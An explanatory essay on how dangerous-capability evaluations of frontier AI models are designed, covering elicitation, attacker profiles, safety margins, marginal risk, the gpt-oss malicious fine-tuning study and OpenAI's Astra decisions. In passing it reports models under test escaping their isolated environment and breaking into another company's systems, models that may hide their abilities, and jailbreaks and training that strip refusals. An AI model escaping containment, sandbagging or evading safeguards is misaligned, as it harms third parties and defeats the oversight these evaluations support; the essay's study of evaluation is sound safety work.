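# Choosing scenarios for dangerous-capability evaluations, and the risk of leaving out adverse cases

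## What a dangerous-capability evaluation tests, and the choices that go into it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run these tests before release and sometimes during training. Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed dangerous-capability evaluations alongside separate tests of alignment, which assess whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm.

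The bar for "severe" harm varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for testing and safeguards, sets the bar at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

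According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a model's danger depends on how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Evaluators call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. An impressive exam result does not make a model dangerous. A state laboratory that already has staff, materials and money may gain a great deal from advice that a novice could not use.

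### From a threat to a decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise evaluators to start with the decision the result will inform. In their running example, someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The next step is to choose a threat scenario, a description of who misuses a model, or how it goes wrong, by what steps and with what resources. They choose an insider, a developer who works at the facility and has no training in cybersecurity. Because an insider can already program and knows the facility, evaluators don't need to test general coding or outside reconnaissance. They still need to test lateral movement, the skill of getting from one machine on a network to more important ones. They then set a threshold, the level at which the skill becomes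 dangerous. One candidate is malicious code that spreads through the network and that standard security tools would probably miss.

Evaluators cannot test a real attack, so they build a proxy task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three common approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that its developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe attackers need but lack. In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a long stretch of the attack in harmless form, and evaluators compare success rates with and without the model's help.

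An evaluation's result can depend on how closely the proxy task resembles the harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. An evaluator would have reported a large uplift from the written task but no detectable uplift from the laboratory work.

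Under OpenAI's April 2025 rules, staff decide in advance what score on each automated test would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The scores go into a report to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can recommend treating the threshold as crossed and preparing safeguards, taking no further action, or commissioning deeper study by experts, and company leadership then decides. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way. The breach happened in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems.

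Astra, an OpenAI model that had no part in that breach, illustrates the whole path. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. That doubt alone led it to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release could also be delayed. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led trials in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions at first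 to a small group of testers. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The choices between the threat and the score

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, software, further training and computing budget. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that reveals less than it could do in plausible use. Almost every choice below can cause it.

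Evaluators choose the threat scenario first, and a mistake in that choice carries through the rest of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example in which experts agree that devising a new pathogen is the bottleneck. A model that fails at this task may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested.

The next choice is how much skill and money the attacker has. Some thresholds already specify an attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice with basic technical training who makes a known agent, while its Critical threshold covers, among other things, an expert who develops a new agent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes basing the effort put into a test on the attacker's profile. A test for a basic attacker might use only jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of its refusals. A test for an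 expert could add further training and purpose-built software, and a test for an organisation could run over many sessions with several people sharing the work. The paper urges evaluators to write down this mapping before they begin. The Frontier Model Forum has more reservations about such pre-registration, because evaluators often discover design flaws only after testing has started. Even so, it is better to write a plan and record any changes to it than to start without one.

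Evaluators also choose the test settings, which are the conditions under which the model works. One setting is the version of the model. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on the public version may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI therefore tests a variant that almost never refuses. The Forum supports this approach, arguing that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals through jailbreaks or basic retraining. Testing with safeguards on is still useful, but it measures what the product would give a member of the public. Readers of a published score need to know which version was tested. For example, the Astra results in *Path to Astra* came from a special-access programme, not the default product.

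Prompts and scaffolds also matter. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. OpenAI says it uses the best scaffolds available at the time. Even a tool as simple as internet access creates a dilemma, which Gekker and colleagues describe for the task of finding security flaws. A model with internet access may look up a known flaw, in which case the test no longer measures discovery. But real attackers are normally online, so a test without access doesn't resemble their situation.

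Whether to include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen material, depends on how the model will be released. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with the means can retrain it. OpenAI provides for fine-tuning in the test when it plans such a release. The case for including fine-tuning is weaker if the weights stay secret, unless the attacker in the scenario could steal them.

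The token budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on a task before the run is stopped, and it serves as a measure of the computing allowed. Some models can do more than others with the same budget. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security firm Irregular's account of its own tests, reports that Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one set of recent browser flaws, and used far fewer tokens. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming equal prices per token. Setting a token budget therefore also means making an assumption about how much money an attacker can spend.

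Evaluators also choose how many attempts the model gets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises fixing the number beforehand and reporting it together with the judge, the stopping rule and how much the attempts depend on one another. The scoring rule may require a complete attack, give partial credit for the steps along the way, or count one success in five tries as a pass. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because disagreement does far more damage once the scores are in.

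The last choice is how long the result must hold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer for better techniques, or treating each result as valid only for a limited time, because improved prompts or tools may bring out abilities months after launch that were out of reach at launch.

### Who makes the choices

The developer makes most of the choices in a dangerous-capability evaluation. It writes the threat scenarios and thresholds into its own framework and sets the release date. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply a low-refusal version or permit fine-tuning. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a release warrants outside testing. A hired tester can bring its own tasks, scaffold and scoring rule, as Irregular did with its FrontierCyber suite, but it has only the access and time that the developer grants. Government institutes are in a similar position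 unless a law gives them more. For Astra, OpenAI committed to working with government agencies and selected safety organisations on capability tests.

In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but objected that they were given less than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged. The assessors' first assignment is alignment and safeguards, so the agreements change little about the choices listed above.

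Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and that match the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. Minimising under-elicitation favours maximum effort, but matching the likely misuser may require much less.

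### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 40 cyber tasks and a rule that requires new safeguards or a delay at a score of 50%. All the figures here are made up.

Staff first test the public version, refusals included, with one attempt per task, and it solves 8 tasks, or 20%. They then test a low-refusal version with a good scaffold, which solves 18, or 45%. When they give this version two attempts per task and count a task as solved if either succeeds, it solves 28, or 70%. The release goes ahead as planned on either of the first two results but not on the third, although the model's underlying abilities are the same in all three tests.

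A second attempt alone can raise the success rate from 45% to 70%. If the model had a 45% chance on every task and the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts would be 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. Real tasks are less uniform. A model that always solved the same 18 of the 40 tasks and never the others would stay at 45% however often it tried, so the report should state how dependent the attempts are.

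Setting the threshold also involves choices. If experts chose 50% as the danger level for a single attempt, comparing a two-attempt score with it overstates the danger. A developer might also act at 40% to keep a safety margin, which is a gap between the measured result and the dangerous level that allows for error and growth. The middle result would then trigger safeguards too.

### Settings today and growth tomorrow

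The example so far concerns a model on the day of the test. A capability-growth scenario is an assumption about how much more capable a model, or its successors, will become within a stated period. Forecasters often measure this growth by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the working time a skilled human would need. CSIS cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

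Suppose the 45% result must hold for six months, until the next test. If the score rises by half a point a month, it reaches 48% and the decision stands. If it rises by two points a month, it passes 50% in the third month and reaches 57% by the next test.

An adverse case is a plausible combination of settings, threat and growth under which the model would be more dangerous than in the evaluator's central case. For test settings, it might be an attacker who has a better scaffold and uses ten times the tokens the evaluator allowed. For growth, it is the faster of the two paths just described. An evaluator who doubts the settings can rerun the test right away, but has to wait or act on a forecast if the doubt is about growth.

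### Three views of how to choose

Some argue that evaluators should test the worst case they can credibly describe and add a safety margin, because missing a dangerous ability is far worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

Another view is that the test should match what a realistic attacker could do, given their skill, money and alternatives. On this view, a test that assumes a more capable attacker leads to restrictions on useful models because of dangers that nobody could bring about.

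On the remaining view, a model's failure on a test cannot show that the model is safe, whichever scenario the evaluator picks, because a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The case for release must then rest on something besides a low score, such as the strength of the safeguards.

The dispute is partly about how far elicitation should go beyond what known attackers achieve, and how large a margin to keep for growth that nobody has yet measured. It is also about the burden of proof, specifically whether a developer may release a model because its tests found no danger, or must first give some other reason to believe the danger is absent or under control.

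## The case for testing the worst credible case and adding a margin

If an evaluator calls a safe model dangerous, the developer spends some weeks on unnecessary safeguards, and users get the product late or with more restrictions. Missing a real danger could contribute to thousands of deaths. People who favour testing the worst credible case think the second mistake is so much worse that evaluators should accept many false alarms to avoid it. They also doubt that a smaller accident would come first as a warning. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

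Suppose precautions cost F whether or not the model is dangerous, and would prevent a loss of M if it is. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss without precautions is p × M, so precautions are worth taking whenever p is greater than F/M. A developer should therefore take them at any probability above 1% if M is 100 times F, but only above 50% if M is twice F. The argument is weakest in its estimate of M, which is a guess about events that have not happened.

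The result also has to hold against next year's attackers, who will have better tools and prompts than today's. OpenAI therefore regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than Google puts into assessing risk. If a model proves more dangerous than the tests indicated, a developer that runs it on its own servers can tighten filters or withdraw the product, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them because other people already have copies.

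### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators who take this view begin by removing the model's refusals and filters. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the public version on harmless subjects. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have no earlier version without refusals and need to build one for the test.

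Attackers can also reach the same abilities without jailbreaks. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed its moderation. A thief or an insider could also take the weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the gap. The researchers tested gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. On a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, the release version scored zero because it refused every question. After the researchers trained the model to stop refusing and added biology training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

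Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish results with and without safeguards, because the two sets of results measure different things. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses harmful requests may be fit for a hosted service, but its developer should not release the weights. A model without dangerous abilities that often fails to refuse may be safe to release now, but its developer knows that the safeguards are not ready for a more capable successor.

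Few of the company reports surveyed in early 2025 met this standard. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions without defining the term, and had not reported results with safeguards on. Google had reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, although its cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini models on any data. Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. The survey is old now, but these gaps explain why a draft of the EU's code of practice called for results both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards also has dangers, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented July's breach of Hugging Face.

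### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone trained it to do harm, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. This went further than removing the model's refusals. Earlier publishers of open weights had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can modify that version.

The team imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train a finished model much further. The team then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training software on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

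They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, until refusals fell to nearly 0% with no loss on general benchmarks. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning, and trained it on public and internal question sets. They also used o3, an older closed OpenAI model, to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They chose this task because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss trailed human experts most on it.

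For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal with standard hacking tools and a web browser, and they blocked sites that carried solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and saved them for the final test.

The biology training improved results substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. The team compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight competitor, with browsing. It was worse than experts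 at finding faults in protocols.

The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, which require many steps in sequence, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The team also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no extra method added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

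OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but "worst case" overstates it, since the study shows the best that one capable team managed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were small and contained no real-world zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's makers). Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved results by having a model hand parts of a task to sub-agents. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. This omission may not matter much, because o4-mini, an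 OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same reduction in biology data, did no better on biology.

The comparison with other open models errs on the side of caution. The team did not fine-tune those models for harm, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the danger gpt-oss adds. But a small increase over existing models is a weak assurance in the long run. The researchers point out that a series of releases could each add a little and together carry open models past the danger level, so they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

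### Setting the alarm below the danger level

A strong test shows what a model can do now, so proponents also set a warning level below the danger level to allow for later gains in capability. Google calls its warning level an alert threshold and its danger level a Critical Capability Level. It designs the alert threshold to trigger if a model might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

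The warning level is the danger level, minus monthly growth times the months between tests, minus an allowance for better elicitation. In the faster path of the earlier invented example, growth adds 12 points in the six months before the next test, so a danger level of 50% gives a warning level of 38%. If staff think attackers could gain another five points from better scaffolds, the warning level falls to 33%. Testing every three months would halve the allowance for growth and raise the warning level from 33% to 39%.

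Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its early warning tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". In the 2026 framework, Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. Google does not give the size of the buffer in that passage. It has also added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant risks that may appear before the critical level.

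When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, usually with extra safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but it also means the margin can shrink just when a model reaches it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the threshold had really been misplaced.

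### What Anthropic and OpenAI now say

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, based the timing of retesting on growth in training compute and on elapsed time. Both are easy to check without debating how dangerous a model is. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

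The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version (2026) instead asks for "a strong argument", which for known chemical and biological weapons should show that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

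Asking for a "strong argument" puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the worst-case view requires. An argument can also account for better scaffolds or weaker safeguards, which a rule based on computing power would miss. But outsiders can't check an argument the way they could check whether Anthropic had kept to a testing interval. Anthropic also presents the standard as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It expects to meet the part on known weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

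The policy does look ahead in one respect. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly caused. Anthropic adds that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, may be sensible.

OpenAI gets much of its margin from using strong tests. Its evaluators aim for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". If a model may be hiding its abilities, they can use a conservative upper estimate instead of the raw score. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and requires extra controls during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical.

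The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the Low and Medium levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong regrets their loss, since they had helped readers place a model on a scale of danger. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the clearer structure but objects that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance.

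By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing an industry-wide warning level, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The limit would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can track perplexity during training, before ordinary benchmarks are useful. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch. A warning level based on perplexity alone would therefore miss some of the improvement that a margin is supposed to cover.

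### "Cannot rule out"

A developer can apply the same threshold by requiring safeguards only once the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or by requiring them until the evidence shows that it is not. OpenAI took the second, more cautious course with Astra when it announced on 7 August, after only a few days of tests, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

This wording matters because of how Critical is defined. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. A few days of testing can hardly show that a model can exploit "many" such systems, but strong early results can make it unreasonable to assume that the model is below the Critical threshold.

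OpenAI acted on the doubt by introducing monitoring across all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, and restricting the model's access to networks and tools. As of 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI applied the same burden of proof to individual alerts, expecting staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

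These precautions required substantial computing and delayed training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. The delay was partly due to doubt about Astra and partly a response to the Hugging Face breach.

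Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Together with the expert-led trials, these results led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical 25 days after the first announcement.

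In this case the doubt was justified. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, a model it later judged Critical would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. But one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms would be wrong, and Astra's early results were unusually strong.

OpenAI also stopped short of applying its strictest written rule. Its 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work. During the weeks when it could not rule out the Critical level, it tightened security and paused some work, but let work that met the new controls continue.

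After the designation, the case for release depended on safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of monitoring backed up the refusals. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release. In November OpenAI said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

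### Where the worst case stops

An evaluator can always imagine a worse case, such as an attacker with ten times the money and a better scaffold. If a test had to cover every such case, no useful model would pass, so the result could not help anyone decide which models to hold back.

In practice, people who hold this view limit the attacker they consider. Wallace and colleagues considered attackers with up to a seven-figure budget who could not train an equivalent model alone. The second limit makes sense because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from its release. In its model card, OpenAI asks for tests of "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. For new biological weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, and says it is interested in teams that would be "realistic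 for real-world threat actors". OpenAI also requires a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and an outcome that people could not already achieve with the tools of 2021.

A developer can also stop where nobody else would try harder. Google, for example, does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into automated AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests. The gpt-oss team stopped on cybersecurity because several further methods had produced almost nothing. Those results are useful evidence, but another team might have had better ideas.

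With these limits, the view is closer to the realistic-attacker view than its name suggests. Wallace and colleagues call their imagined adversary "realistic", but they still chose a very capable attacker over a typical one. Holders of the view also differ in counting doubt against release. Open weights make even a sensible limit hard to maintain. A million dollars will buy more computing in five years, and the weights will still be in circulation, so any budget assumed for the attacker also needs to specify the date it applies to.

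Outside teams can use the gpt-oss weights to check whether the margin was large enough. They can fine-tune the same model, record what they spend, and rerun those of OpenAI's tests that are public. If a team with a smaller budget clearly beats OpenAI's fine-tuned version, the supposed worst case was too mild. If capable teams keep trying for several years and nobody comes close, a less demanding test would have been enough. To allow a similar check on "cannot rule out", developers would need to publish every precautionary decision, what it cost, and whether later evidence confirmed the danger. Astra is one confirmed case so far, and estimating a false-alarm rate would take many more cases.

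## The case for testing what a realistic attacker could do

The gpt-oss team planned for an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but most people who might misuse a model have neither. Supporters of testing realistic attackers want evaluators to start from the people who might plausibly try to misuse one, assume the skill, money, time and access those people would have, and count only what the model adds to what they could already do.

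Advocates of this approach argue that a model supplies only part of what an attack requires. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to spread it. Controls on materials may therefore matter more than anything the model can explain, and attackers may already have tools that suit them better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes both points in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST also warns that a cheap benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. A developer that acts on the benchmark alone may spend months guarding against an attack nobody could carry out.

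NIST only partly takes this position, since it also advises evaluators to get the best performance they can out of a model and to consider a safety margin. Its advice is voluntary. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no further step after public comments closed in March.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists when people have search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this idea for models with public weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, lists its six steps. An assessor describes the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and examines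 existing defences. The assessor then gives evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions partly because they covered different steps of the framework. The lack of evidence does not show that the marginal risk is small, although people sometimes cite the framework as if it did.

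Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine and a 3% chance with the model. If 1,000 such attackers tried, the model would add 10 successful attacks to the 20 expected without it.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. Here the ratio is 1.5. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks with different scoring, but they can hide the scale of the harm. A rise from 40% to 60% also gives 1.5, yet it adds 200 successes per 1,000 attempts. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

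For common crimes, evaluators can start from the harm that already occurs each year. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time on each operation. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing harm. NIST cautions that the figure could be lower, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

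A model may also make each attack more likely to succeed or enable more people to attempt one, and these effects multiply. If each attacker made 1.25 times as many attempts, attempts succeeded 1.2 times as often, and there were 1.5 times as many attackers, total harm would be 2.25 times as high. A test that measured only one of these effects would miss most of the increase.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to nine attack scenarios and recommends using the estimates to rank risks and judge their direction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using expected harm, with the baseline kept separate, to derive limits that apply across companies. Such limits would make developers' claims comparable but would depend on estimates that are still rough.

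The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of test. NIST counts existing AI models among the tools attackers already have. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, 20% with last year's best model and 25% with a new one. The new model's success rate is 15 percentage points higher than the internet baseline but only 5 points higher than last year's model. Reporting both differences would show the gradual increase that the gpt-oss team warned about.

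### How an attacker profile sets the test

For biological and chemical attacks, NIST separates states from non-state actors and suggests three profiles for non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Evaluators then rate each profile's laboratory experience, time, access to materials and ability to use AI, which includes building tools around a model, retraining it on private data, stealing its weights and getting past its safeguards.

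The attacker's skills, resources and access to the model determine the test settings. To represent a novice with an ordinary chatbot subscription, evaluators would recruit novices and give them the public product with its safeguards on, along with any jailbreaks already in circulation. They would allow plenty of time but little computing power. To represent a criminal gang that attacks companies, they would bring in skilled operators with professional hacking tools and set a token budget based on what the gang might expect to earn. If the gang could steal the model's weights, the test would also need a version without safeguards.

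The profile also limits the number of attempts, since an attacker who must stay hidden can't make hundreds. NIST wants participants to have as much time as the attacker would. If evaluators must fit a project of several weeks into a few hours, they should make the task smaller. If testers have less expertise or time than the attacker, evaluators can compensate by giving them more access to the model or an easier task.

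A narrow profile can save a lot of work. The decision-maker in Gekker and colleagues' insider example cares only about infrastructure in one country over the next year. If that country has no nuclear plants, evaluators don't need to test attacks on them. They can run the model's malicious code against the security products that operators use now or will install within the year, and treat the model as dangerous if the code spreads and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The result is useful, but only until the operators change their defences.

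### The laboratory trial

The best evidence for this view comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

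Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group had made them.

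Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this difference was also not statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm to performance, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by those limits gives rates of about 4.5% and 15.5% with AI access.

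AI users did get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An evaluator who recorded only completed sequences would have missed these differences.

The measured benefit of AI was much larger in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. On three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is not a precise measure of how much less AI helps with laboratory work. But the gap does show why a high score on written biology problems is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the work.

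Hong and colleagues offer some explanations. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

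The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

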